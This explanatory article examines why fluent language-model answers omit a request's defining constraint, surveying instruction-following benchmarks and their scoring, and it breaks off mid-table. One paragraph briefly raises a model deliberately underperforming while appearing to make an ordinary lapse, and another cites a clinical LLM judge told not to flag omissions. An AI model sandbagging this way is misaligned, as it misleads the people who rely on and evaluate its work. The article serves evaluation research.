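# Why fluent AI answers leave out the constraint that defines the request

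## What it means to drop a defining constraint

Replies from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are usually fluent and often accurate, but they can still miss the one condition that defines the request. Suppose someone asks for a birthday cake recipe and says that one of the guests can't eat eggs. The model replies with a vanilla sponge recipe that has sensible quantities, the right oven temperature, and four eggs. The recipe is accurate and would make a nice cake, but that guest couldn't eat it.

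A *constraint* here is a single condition that a response must meet, whether the request states it or the purpose of the request implies it. The cake request has several: the reply must be a recipe, for a cake, fit for a birthday, without eggs. A *defining constraint* is one without which the response does not answer this request, however good it is otherwise. An *omission failure* is a coherent response that leaves a constraint unaddressed. (Some researchers use "omission constraint" for something else, a rule that forbids an action, as in the title *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026). The egg rule happens to be a prohibition too, but the failure lies in taking no account of it.)

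The cake example is invented, but similar errors have been documented. Niszczota and Rybicka (2023), in *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, examined 56 diets that ChatGPT wrote for hypothetical people with food allergies. Most correctly left out the allergen, but a later review, *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, notes that almond milk appeared in nut-free diets. *Med-Diet*, an evaluation of meal planning for chronic disease, reports that GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, for patients with hyperthyroidism. Both studies describe such errors as exceptions, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

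### The deletion test

A reply has dropped a defining constraint, rather than failed in some lesser way, if it doesn't answer the original request but would be a good answer with the constraint deleted. For example, the vanilla sponge would be exactly what the person asked for if the request had left out the sentence about the guest.

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) formalizes a similar idea as intent hallucination, in which the model answers as if a constraint were missing or replaced. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) instead adds constraints one at a time. For an instruction with five constraints, a model wrote one response from the first constraint alone, another from the first two, and so on up to all five, and people then ranked the responses. The early responses are omission failures by construction, because the model wrote them without the later constraints.

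If someone asks for a 100-word summary and gets 105 words, the reply breaks a constraint, but it is still a summary of the right text and most readers would accept it, so the constraint was not a defining one. But if the summary has to go into a form that rejects anything over 100 words, the reply is unusable and the limit is a defining constraint. Whether a constraint is defining depends on what the person needs the answer for, so no list of rule types can settle it in advance. This is a difficulty for the published tests, most of which count formatting rules like this one.

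Misreading a constraint is different from dropping it. A reply might take "can't eat eggs" to mean yolks only, and offer a cake made with whipped whites and a note on why it avoids yolks. This cake fails the guest as badly as the sponge does, but the note would be odd in an answer to the request without the egg constraint, so the constraint did affect the reply. Hao and colleagues also distinguish misinterpretation from omission, though they use "misinterpretation" mainly for replies to things the user never supplied, such as a summary of an article that nobody attached.

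A reply that plainly warns that it doesn't meet the constraint is not an omission failure. "I couldn't find an egg-free sponge that will hold three tiers, so this one uses eggs" leaves the request unmet, but it addresses the constraint, and the host knows to look elsewhere. In practice the line can blur, because a reply can mention the mismatch but smooth it over, which is still an omission. When asked for Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe, GPT-4o listed Ferdinand Magellan, remarking that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues count this as an omission, though Magellan also died before the voyage ended, so the example is less clean than they make it. They found that replies often acknowledged a poor fit and then gave the ill-fitting answer anyway, typically a famous name.

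Constraints that follow only from the user's purpose are the hardest to test. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, describe an assistant that correctly recalled its user's tree-nut allergy but, when the user wanted a macaron recipe, gave one with almond flour. The allergy was at least stated, so a test can delete it, but some constraints are never stated. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has a model create "crucial omissions" by removing a detail that the response needs in order to be correct, safe or functional, then smoothing the surrounding text to hide the gap. One of its sample user complaints is "Add the baking powder." People who ask for a cake don't say that it must rise. Testing such a case requires writing the implied constraint into the request first, and people may disagree about what belongs there. Li and colleagues dealt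 with this by having experts confirm, for each of their 125 tasks, that the personal fact changes the right answer.

### Errors, refusals and unfinished answers

An answer that leaves out something important may consist entirely of true sentences, so a reader may have no false statement to look up, as they would with a factual error. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of replies about mental health, describes omission as an often "silent" failure and argues that evaluators should treat it as a primary safety outcome rather than a supplement to hallucination (invented content).

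Dropping a defining constraint differs from refusing, which withholds the answer. *CL-bench* (2026) records a case close to the border between the two. GPT-5.2 had standing instructions to write quick recipes without dairy or peanuts, and a user wanted help with oxtail mac and cheese. The model correctly declined to use dairy but never produced a dairy-free version. It followed the constraint without providing the dish, which is the reverse of answering a request for an egg-free cake with a recipe that uses eggs.

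An unfinished answer is also different from one that drops a constraint. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) grades the two faults separately. It classes output that stops mid-sentence as incomplete, and "antibiotic given" as an omission when the record specifies one gram of ceftriaxone every 24 hours. The second answer is finished and true, but a doctor could not act on it because it leaves out the drug, dose and frequency.

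A model that deliberately underperforms, ignoring a constraint it could have met, may produce exactly the same text as one that makes an ordinary lapse. Distinguishing the two would require evidence of how the reply was produced, such as the model's reasoning or its results on the same task under other conditions. The term "omission failure" describes the reply, not its cause.

### How a language model produces an answer

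A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, then picks one. A constraint can affect the reply only by changing those probabilities. If the model writes "four eggs" in a recipe that was supposed to have no eggs, it then generates the rest of the recipe based on text that includes them.

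The *context window* is the text that the model can take in at one time. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation, any attached documents and the reply so far. If a fact about this particular user is not in the window, it cannot affect the answer.

*Attention* is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It gives each earlier token a weight and mixes the information from those tokens in proportion. The weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one part of the text leaves less for the others. Current models repeat this process many times for every token they write.

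A model trained only to predict the next token of web text may not do what a user wants, so developers train it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base model names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders and calendar trivia, while a model with the further training answers in two sentences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method of *training on human preferences*. People write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request. Developers then train the model to produce the kind of answer that ranks high.

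The last step needs a *reward model*, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a single score. If responses A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. Lambert calls this signal a proxy at best. The score also covers the whole response, so it doesn't show whether any single constraint was met. For evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues did have people record separately whether each response satisfied the constraint in the instruction. They noticed that their model did worse when an instruction contained several constraints, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France".

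An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade a model's output. Judges are far cheaper than human graders, and researchers use them to score tests and supply training signals. They process the response through the same context window and attention mechanism as the model that wrote it.

### Missing content before chatbots

Engineers saw this fault in machine translation well before AI chatbots were in common use. Older translation programs worked phrase by phrase and kept a tally of the source words they had translated. For a four-word sentence, the tally started at 0, 0, 0, 0, and the program finished when every entry was 1. The neural systems that replaced them kept no tally and stopped when they produced an end-of-sentence mark, even if some source words remained untranslated.

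*Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) reports a test in which two people judged translations of 200 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. The standard neural system left 25.0% of the source words untranslated and needlessly repeated 4.5%, yet it scored higher for fluency (3.54) than for faithfulness to the source (3.06). One source text gave a basketball player's scoring average and said that his team had won four games and lost eight since his surgery three weeks earlier. The translation garbled the average and left out the team's record.

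To fix this, they brought the tally back in a softer form. The system added up the attention that each source word had received so far and fed the totals into the next attention step, which shifted weight towards neglected words. Omissions fell to 16.7%, which still left out about one word in six. *Modeling Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found the same imbalance in another system, with 8.8% of source words left out and 1.7% translated too often. A 2019 survey, *Neural Machine Translation*, reported that neural translation systems tend to favour fluency over adequacy.

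Systems that turn data into text had a version of this problem closer to the egg cake example. Their input is a short list of facts, or *slots*, such as a restaurant's name, area, customer rating and whether it suits families. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) prints an output that places the Phoenix pub in Riverside, near the Crowne Plaza Hotel, and mentions its high customer rating. The input also had a "family friendly" slot, but the output leaves it out, and the part of the text meant to express it contains only a full stop.

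The usual measure in this field is the *slot error rate*, which *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) computes as

(missed + added + wrong values + repetitions) / total slots.

In that comparison of competing systems, missing information was the most common fault, and systems that made up less information tended to leave out more. The measure weights all slots equally, so omitting "family friendly" counts no more than omitting the name of the nearby hotel, even though "family friendly" may be the only slot that matters to a parent with two small children.

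Researchers largely solved this version of the problem. *Search and Learn* (2021) reached 98–99% coverage of the input slots with little training data. But these systems had a great advantage because their input listed the things to mention in a form that a program could check, and people who write to a chatbot don't supply such a list.

### Where a constraint can go missing

A constraint can drop out during training, when the system reads the request, when the model selects what to answer, when it writes the answer, or when the answer is checked.

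A constraint can be lost at the reading stage before the model computes anything. Assistants with long-term memory usually search their stored notes for ones that resemble the current request and add them to the context window. A note about a nut allergy does not resemble a request for macarons, so the search can miss it. Li and colleagues tested six such memory systems. The systems recalled the stored facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly, but applied them to an indirect request in at most 14.4% of cases. When the fact was placed in the prompt, the same underlying model succeeded in 84.0% of cases and failed in the other 16% despite having the fact. The researchers had excluded every task in which the note obviously resembled the request, so these figures describe hard cases, not ordinary use.

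Those later losses are harder to see from outside the model. In the car wash question, for instance, the short distance leads models to answer "walk", although the car has to be there. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, examined the internal workings of eight models that had to turn a simulated customer's wishes into a database query. When they blocked attention to the words in which the customer had given a value, the share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking attention to other stretches of text of the same length changed almost nothing.

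The researchers then sorted the constraints that models left out of their queries. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 687 omissions. In 230 of them, its internal state just before the query barely registered the missing field, and in 38 it registered the field but favoured a wrong value. In 197 the measurements showed neither problem, so the constraint seemed to be available but unused. The other 222 were unclear. The researchers then typed only the name of the missing field and let the model continue. This repaired 93% of the omissions in which the constraint had been available but unused, against 48% of those in which it had barely registered. For a Llama model the figures were 49% and 13%.

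Dokme and Heck offer these labels as diagnostics and do not claim to have found separate mechanisms. The models are also fairly small, and a field in a database query is more clearly defined than a constraint such as a guest who cannot eat eggs. Still, much of the loss seems to happen during writing, after the model has the constraint in usable form.

A check on AI output can be designed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of an LLM judge used commercially on AI-written clinical notes. The prompt instructed the judge not to count or flag it as an error when a note left out information from the consultation.

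Training can teach a model to leave out constraints. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) examined restaurant descriptions from systems whose training examples often left out facts from the input. In a hand check of 100 outputs, missing facts were the main problem. After the researchers corrected the training examples that left out facts, the outputs became nearly perfect. Training on human preferences can cause the same fault, because if people rank a polished but incomplete answer above a plainer complete one, the reward model will learn that ranking.

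## How tests check whether each part of a request was met

To measure how often models drop constraints, researchers list the constraints in a request and check whether the response meets each one. They can then report the *constraint-level pass rate*, which is the share of individual constraints met, and the *task-level pass rate*, which is the share of requests for which the response meets every constraint. If a model answers ten requests with five constraints each and misses exactly one constraint in each request, its constraint-level pass rate is 80% and its task-level pass rate is zero.

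### Checks by program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard test of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They used only rules that a short program can check, and left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because people can disagree about whether a text is funny. Their 25 types of rule include a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a certain number of times, a ban on commas, and a reply in capital letters. For each type, they wrote a *verifier*, a program that checks whether a response meets the constraint.

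The researchers made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three rules to a basic task, such as writing an essay. They then used a model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

Even these rules are sometimes hard to check. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks stop the program from finding an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore also computed a looser score. They ran the verifier on several edited copies of each response, such as one without the bold marks or one without the first line, and accepted the response if any copy passed. The email then passes, but so do some responses that break a rule, since deleting the first line can bring an overlong reply under its word limit. On the strict score, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual rules in 2023,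 and every rule in 76.9% of the prompts.

IFEval does not check whether a response completes the basic task. In one prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The verifier checks only the word limit, so a short paragraph on an unrelated topic would pass.

Formatting rules like this stand in for the constraints people care about. Researchers use them because a program can check them, but they seldom define a request. The ice rink question would be the same without its word limit. One exception among the 25 rule types is the requirement to reply entirely in a given language, because someone who reads only Hindi can't use an answer in English.

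IFEval can still show whether a stated rule affects the response at all, and a model that ignored every formatting rule would probably ignore the rule against eggs too. Otherwise, its scores are weak evidence of whether a model will follow the constraint that defines a request. Errors in counting words may have nothing to do with how a model handles ingredients, so a model that counts perfectly might still put eggs in the cake.

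The test has also become too easy to separate the best models. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models now score nearly perfectly on it, and proposes a harder test. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such scores hold when the prompts change slightly. Its test, IFEval++, adds nine close variants of each of the 541 original prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a compatible constraint that the verifier doesn't check, and three change a value or the task, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if it passes the original prompt and all nine variants.

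GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on the sets of ten versions. The worst of the 46 models, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, lost 61.8% of its original score. Part of this drop comes from stricter marking, because passing all ten versions is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time. Its actual score is higher, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain sets.

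Most models handled rewording well, but scores were lower when Dong and colleagues added the extra constraint or changed a value. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, they changed only the requested length, in steps of ten words, and going from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could be enough to make many responses fail. So passing once on one prompt is weak evidence that a model reliably keeps that constraint. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that IFEval++, like IFEval, doesn't check whether the response does the task, which is the main gap in both tests.

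### Questions and rubrics

A program can't easily check whether a recipe suits a beginner or a letter answers a complaint. For constraints like these, researchers break the request into yes-or-no questions and have a person or an LLM answer them.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, did this for 500 instructions, which gave 2,250 questions. One instruction is to make a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews. Its three questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is designed for hotel guests, and whether it helps them to write reviews. The score is a constraint-level pass rate:

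score = number of "yes" answers / number of questions.

A near miss counts as a "no". If the instruction is to write ten one-sentence reviews and one review has two sentences, the response fails the question of whether each review is one sentence long.

When three experts graded the same responses, they agreed more often on questions about single constraints than on an overall mark from 1 to 5, especially for complicated instructions. A grader giving an overall mark has to decide how much credit a partly met request deserves, which leaves more room for disagreement than a question about one constraint.

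InFoBench comes closer than IFEval to testing the constraints that define a request. In the simpler half of its instructions, about two-thirds of the constraints concern content. But every question counts equally. "Is the generated text a questionnaire?" is worth one point out of three, although a text that is not a questionnaire doesn't answer the request. A strict grader would presumably mark such a text as failing the other two questions as well, since both refer to "the generated questionnaire". That depends on how the questions happen to be worded, and strict grading would not help with the cake, where "Does the recipe serve twelve?" has the same answer with or without eggs.

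FollowBench, another test from 2024, also relies on an LLM judge, but it adds constraints to an instruction one at a time so researchers can see how results change as the request grows.

In both cases the list of questions has to capture what the request needs, and the person who made the request is best placed to write it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Experts wrote its 1,645 prompts, and the expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its *rubric*, a list of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria, which other people then reviewed. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, graded each response against the criteria one by one, and a response succeeded only if it met all of them.

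The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 77.9% of the prompts. It did better on single requests (86.9%) than on conversations where it had to carry constraints over from earlier messages (73.9%) or follow a developer's standing instructions (72.8%). These percentages don't measure how often GPT-5 fails in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed.

Criteria written by people can still miss what matters most. For the single requests, He and colleagues asked for at least six instructions each, drawn from tone, format, style, structure, length, spelling, prohibitions and rules that depend on one another. Many of these concern how the reply is written more than what it is about. A prohibition could be the egg rule or a ban on exclamation marks, and both would count the same in the published score.

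### FAITHQA and the Constraint Score

Hao and colleagues use their term "intent hallucination" for replies that omit or misread part of a request. They tried to give some constraints more weight than others. Their test, FAITHQA, starts from a formal definition.

Let q be a request and C(q) = {c₁, …, c_k} the set of its constraints. Write P(· | q) for the probabilities that a model assigns to all possible responses. Ideally, the response would depend on the constraints and on nothing else:

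P(· | q) = P(· | C(q)).

In an intent hallucination, the model responds as if one of the request's constraints were missing or replaced. The response then comes from P(· | Ĉ(q)), where Ĉ(q) is the altered set of constraints. For the birthday cake request, C(q) contains "recipe", "cake", "birthday" and "no eggs", and Ĉ(q) leaves out "no eggs".

The definition is close to the deletion test, but a grader can't observe Ĉ(q) and has to infer it from the response. A response can fail to meet a constraint that did influence the model. For example, one FAITHQA task asks for a poem in which every line has exactly seven words. A model that writes lines of six, seven and eight words has probably tried to follow the rule and failed. Hao and colleagues attribute such failures to the way models break text into tokens, yet their test still counts the poem as an intent hallucination. Its failure rates therefore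 include constraints the model tried to meet as well as those it neglected.

To grade a response, GPT-4o first splits the request into constraints and sorts them into three classes. Places, times, subjects and actions are *mandatory*. Quantities and qualifiers, such as "traditional" in "traditional festivals", are *important*. Everything else is *optional*, including exclusions. GPT-4o then decides whether the response satisfies each constraint, and the *Constraint Score* is

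CS = 10 × (3m + 2i + o) / (3M + 2I + O).

M, I and O are the numbers of mandatory, important and optional constraints in the request, and m, i and o are the numbers the response satisfies. Hao and colleagues treat a score of 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial satisfaction, and anything lower as a major failure.

They chose the weights of 3, 2 and 1 by intuition, partly to compensate for requests usually containing more mandatory constraints than optional ones. But giving the most weight to the most common class makes the rarer constraints count for even less. The egg rule is an exclusion and falls in the lowest class. So does "not born in England or Portugal", from another of their requests, which GPT-4o answered with Magellan.

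FAITHQA contains 20,068 requests, of which only 5,000 test for omission. These ask either for a list of items that meet several conditions or for a story or poem that follows several rules. The rest remove a document that the model needs and test whether it notices. Hao and colleagues ran seven models on samples of 150 requests from each category. On the factual lists, the share of responses with a perfect score ranged from 20% for Mistral 7B to 57% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o's average Constraint Score on those lists was 8.62 out of 10, but only 49% of its responses were perfect, so a high average doesn't mean that most responses met every condition.

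All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study includes no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The percentages therefore say little about current systems. Some of the conclusions also go further than the results. Hao and colleagues state that the share of perfect responses consistently falls as requests gain constraints. Their figures for two of the strongest models on the factual lists show something less regular:

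| Topic | GPT-4o, fewer constraints | GPT-4o, more constraints | Llama 3 70B, fewer constraints | Llama 3 70B, more constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 51% | 36% | 48% | 66% |
| History | 70% | 43% | 52% | 63% |
| Technology | 42% | 53% | 57% | 56% |

Llama 3 70B did clearly better on the harder questions about culture and history than on the simpler ones, and GPT-4o did better on the harder questions about technology. With 150 questions in each cell, chance could shift a score by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 48% to 66%. Hao and colleagues also built the simpler questions around well-known subjects and the harder ones around obscure subjects, so even where scores fell, the number of constraints may not have been the reason.

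A second measure, "Fact", has a more basic problem, which is that the paper's definition of it contradicts the conclusion drawn from it. The paper defines it as the percentage of flawed responses that are factually accurate. On the easier history questions, it was 30% for GPT-4o and 72% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. By that definition, most of GPT-4o's flawed answers contained a factual error that a fact-checker could have found. But Hao and colleagues conclude from the lower figures of larger models that fact-checking becomes less effective as models grow. This would follow if the measure were the share of flawed responses that do contain errors. Until somebody settles what the numbers measure, readers can't use them to judge whether fact-checking catches omissions.

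Hao and colleagues also compared the Constraint Score with human judgment. On 1,000 responses, its average squared difference from the human scores was 0.50, against 4.72 for an LLM judge that rated each response from 1 to 10. But the human graders had been told to compute the Constraint Score themselves, using the same three classes. The close match with their scores shows that GPT-4o can apply the scheme much as people do, but not that people who asked for these things would rank the responses in the same order.

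The finding most relevant to defining constraints is that models failed more often on subjects and actions than on places, times and quantities, particularly in creative writing and in the tasks with a missing document. If this holds up, it is worrying, because the subject and action usually define a request. For someone who wants a cake for twelve people, a pie recipe is a worse failure than a recipe for a cake that serves ten.

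There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. Every request has a subject and an action, while a place or a time is optional, so responses may have had more chances to fail on the first two. The paper does not explain whether the comparison allows for this. The paper also reports that models often got the number of words per line wrong, which looks like a failure on quantity and is hard to reconcile with the result. Finally, in the tasks with a missing document, models that erred usually invented the document or changed the job, which is different from leaving out something the user had stated.

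### Nine constraints out of ten

The choice of score matters most when a response gets nearly everything right. Suppose someone asks for a recipe for a lemon birthday cake that serves twelve, has two layers and is easy enough for a beginner, with metric quantities and numbered steps, and without eggs. That makes ten constraints:

| Constraint | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| It is a recipe | mandatory (action) | 3 |
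| It is for a cake | mandatory (subject) | 3 |
| Lemon flavour | important (qualifier) | 2 |
| Fit for a birthday | important (qualifier) | 2 |
| Serves twelve | important (quantity) | 2 |
| Two layers | important (quantity) | 2 |
| Easy enough for a beginner | important (qualifier) | 2 |
| Metric quantities | optional | 1 |
| Numbered steps | optional | 1 |
| No eggs | optional (exclusion) | 1 |

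The weights add up to 19. Three example replies each break one constraint. The first uses eggs, the second doesn't number its steps, and the third serves only eight.

| Reply | Plain average | Constraint Score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains eggs | 90% | 9.5 | fail |
| Steps not numbered | 90% | 9.5 | fail |
| Serves eight | 90% | 8.9 | fail |

The plain average is the same for all three replies. On the Constraint Score, the first reply's cake, which the guest can't eat, ties with the second, which only lacks numbered steps, and ranks above the third, which is slightly small but which everybody can eat. The first reply's 9.5 also counts as strong adherence. A different grader might class "no eggs" as a qualifier with a weight of 2, but the first reply would still score 9.0 and stay in the top band.

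Moving the egg rule into the mandatory class doesn't solve the problem either. The total weight becomes 21, the first reply earns 18 of it, and its score is 8.6. To lower that score to 7, the egg rule would need a weight of nearly 8, more than two and a half times that of "it is a recipe", and the weight would have to be larger still if the request had more constraints. Better weights reduce the error but can't remove it, because an average lets success on one constraint make up for failure on another, and by definition nothing can make up for failure on a defining constraint. *TOWER* (2024) proposes weights for InFoBench's questions, and it has the same limit as long as the result is a weighted average.

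All-or-nothing scoring rejects both the cake with eggs and the recipe with unnumbered steps, even though the host would happily use the second. A low task-level pass rate could therefore mean that a model often ruins its answers or that it often makes trivial slips, and these problems need different fixes.

Under the definition, a response that misses any defining constraint would score zero, and any other response would get the average of its results on the remaining constraints. This is easy to calculate, but someone who knows what the answer is for has to mark the defining constraints. In the meantime, researchers could publish results for each constraint separately so that readers can see which ones failed.

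### Rules for agents

An *agent* is a model that acts through software tools, for example by searching a database or sending an email. Its developer usually gives it a long set of standing instructions, some of which apply only in certain situations.

In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the standing instructions of 50 real agents, including the coding assistant Cursor, and paired them with user queries. The resulting 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The best of the 15 models satisfied every constraint in 27.2% of the prompts.

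Models were especially bad at following conditional rules, which have the form "if this happens, do that". Depending on the model, responses met 24% to 42% of the conditional rules whose conditions held, compared with 46% to 60% of rules stated outright. To find out why, Qi and colleagues deleted the conditions from the conditional rules that four of the models had failed, so that the rules always applied. The model then complied in more than 30% of cases. They conclude that in those cases the model could follow the rule but had not recognised that it applied.

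Deleting a condition also changes the prompt's wording, which may explain some of those reversals. Results on IFEval++ show that small changes to a prompt can turn a failure into a pass. Qi and colleagues don't report what happens when the wording changes but the condition stays.

Conditional rules still model the egg problem better than word limits do. An airline might tell its booking agent to offer step-free seats if a passenger uses a wheelchair. Most passengers would never notice if the agent missed this rule, but it defines the request for a passenger who uses a wheelchair. AGENTIF doesn't separate rules like this from minor ones, such as how to format Markdown if the reply uses it.

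Qi and colleagues also examined 50 tool-use errors from each of the four models. The two main kinds were using a tool that the instructions ruled out and not using one they required. Reasoning models left required tools unused more often, perhaps because they relied on what they had learned in training. A skipped tool can be hard to spot. If an agent is supposed to check the stock list before answering a customer but doesn't, its reply may look the same as one based on the list.

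The models in AGENTIF date from 2024 and early 2025. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer ones, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on office and household errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In one errand, a user asks the agent to answer her husband's email and arrange a different time for dinner. She also asks it to text him afterwards so that he checks his email, close the related reminders, and sign both messages "Love, Clara".

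MultiVerse grades the outcome separately from the instructions about how to reach it. A program and an LLM judge check the final state of the services, for instance whether the husband received one suitable reply. A second judge checks the agent's final message to the user, and a third checks whether the agent obeyed the added instructions. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. The best combination of model and surrounding software succeeded 70.0% of the time on average.

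In the two groups of tasks with added instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final report but broke an instruction. A test that checked only outcomes would have counted these as successes. The figure is a share of failures, not of all attempts, and the task writers made the tasks hard by taking errands that a reference model could complete and adding instructions meant to make it fail. The result shows that current models can finish a job and still break the user's rules, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

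The broken instructions also varied in importance. Models most often violated rules about the content and format of their replies, when to ask for clarification, and procedures such as avoiding redundant tool calls. MultiVerse counts it as a failure if the agent forgets either to write "Love, Clara" or to send the text message. The dinner can go ahead without the sign-off, but without the text the husband may not see the new time until it's too late.

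Some MultiVerse tasks leave out a detail that only the user can supply, such as their preferred dinner time, and a simulated user reveals it if the agent asks. In the tasks built around such gaps, the agent never asked the user in 29.5% of attempts. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. The few that succeeded without asking usually did so because the agent's default choice happened to be right or because it could use clues in other records. In one case, GPT 5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls searching the services for information that only the user had. The same model, running in simpler software, asked the user and got the answer.

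## Why joint success falls as constraints are added

A model can be good at following single instructions and still seldom follow every instruction in a request. Suppose that it meets any one constraint with probability p, and that meeting one makes no difference to its chance of meeting another. The chance that it meets all k constraints is then

P(all k met) = p^k.

If a reply meets each constraint with probability p = 0.95, independently of the others, it meets all of seven constraints about 70% of the time and all of fourteen about 49%. To meet all seven 90% of the time, p would have to be about 0.985.

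The formula holds p fixed, but adding constraints might also make each one harder to meet. In that case, p would fall and joint success would drop faster. If p stays at 0.95, the host who needs a cake without eggs gets a recipe that breaks the egg rule 5% of the time, whether the request has three constraints or fourteen. The recipe is far more likely to break at least one constraint when there are fourteen, but the extra constraints make it more likely to break the egg rule only if they lower p.

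The fall in joint success is well established. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tests prompts with 10 to 160 rules, describes the decline as "multiply-replicated". In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave models up to ten rules at once. They could predict the share of fully correct responses from the number of rules alone, with an error of about 10%, according to Kutomanov's survey of this research, *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Whether p also falls is less settled, and the two most detailed recent tests have conflicting results.

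### Up to twelve constraints at once

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each request gave a topic and between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn at random from 36 types. The types included an exact number of sentences, a letter to avoid, a table of a given size, and sentences whose first letters spell a word. One program removed contradictory combinations, such as three sentences whose first letters must spell a five-letter word, and other programs checked the responses.

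Here p did fall. Averaged over the models, the constraint-level pass rate closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

so each further constraint cut the rate by about 8% of its value. Vasileva fitted this curve to requests with up to eight constraints, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points on average. The task-level pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

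Each added constraint removes about 31% of the remaining joint success. The fitted curve has no sharp break, although Vasileva calls the decline a phase transition. In this study, a model's limit is the smallest number of constraints at which it meets all of them less than half the time. This cut-off was chosen for convenience and doesn't mark a change in the model's behaviour. The limit was 7 for GPT-5.5, 6 for Claude 4.7 Opus, 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 3 or fewer for the other twelve models. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

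| Model | Constraint-level pass rate, one constraint | Constraint-level pass rate, eight constraints | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |

How well a model followed a single constraint poorly predicted how well it followed eight at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Claude 4.7 Opus on single constraints but less than half as well on sets of eight.

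Some of these differences reflect the test's settings. Most models could produce at most 4,096 tokens, and some used so many on reasoning that they had too few left for the answer. When Vasileva gave Claude 4.7 Opus 16,384 tokens, it rose from tenth place to second. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the possible requests that they failed. The drop to 5.7% therefore overstates how often models write a finished answer that leaves something out.

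Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling a model to plan before it wrote had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the plan than with a control prompt. A second pass, in which the model checked and revised its own answer, did not change the task-level pass rate for Claude 4.7 Opus, but raised it by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

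The third remedy was to make five attempts and count the request as met if any attempt passed. If a model has a 20% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, at least one of five should pass 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% of the time. The gains were only about two-fifths of what this calculation predicts, because models often failed the same requests again. At best, retries and self-correction raised the limit by one or two constraints. If the same holds for recipes, a host who gets a cake recipe with eggs and simply asks again may well get another with eggs.

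### How far the product rule holds

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so joint success is roughly the product of the separate rates, but the averages don't fit this. With eight constraints, models met each one 40.7% of the time on average. If failures were independent, models would meet all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.407^8). The actual task-level pass rate was 5.7%, roughly 75 times as high.

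The constraints may still be independent despite this gap, because averaging over different groups of models can produce it. Suppose half the models meet each constraint 75% of the time and the other half meet each one 5% of the time, and that the constraints are independent within each group.

| | Each constraint met | All eight met |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models | 75% | 10.0% |
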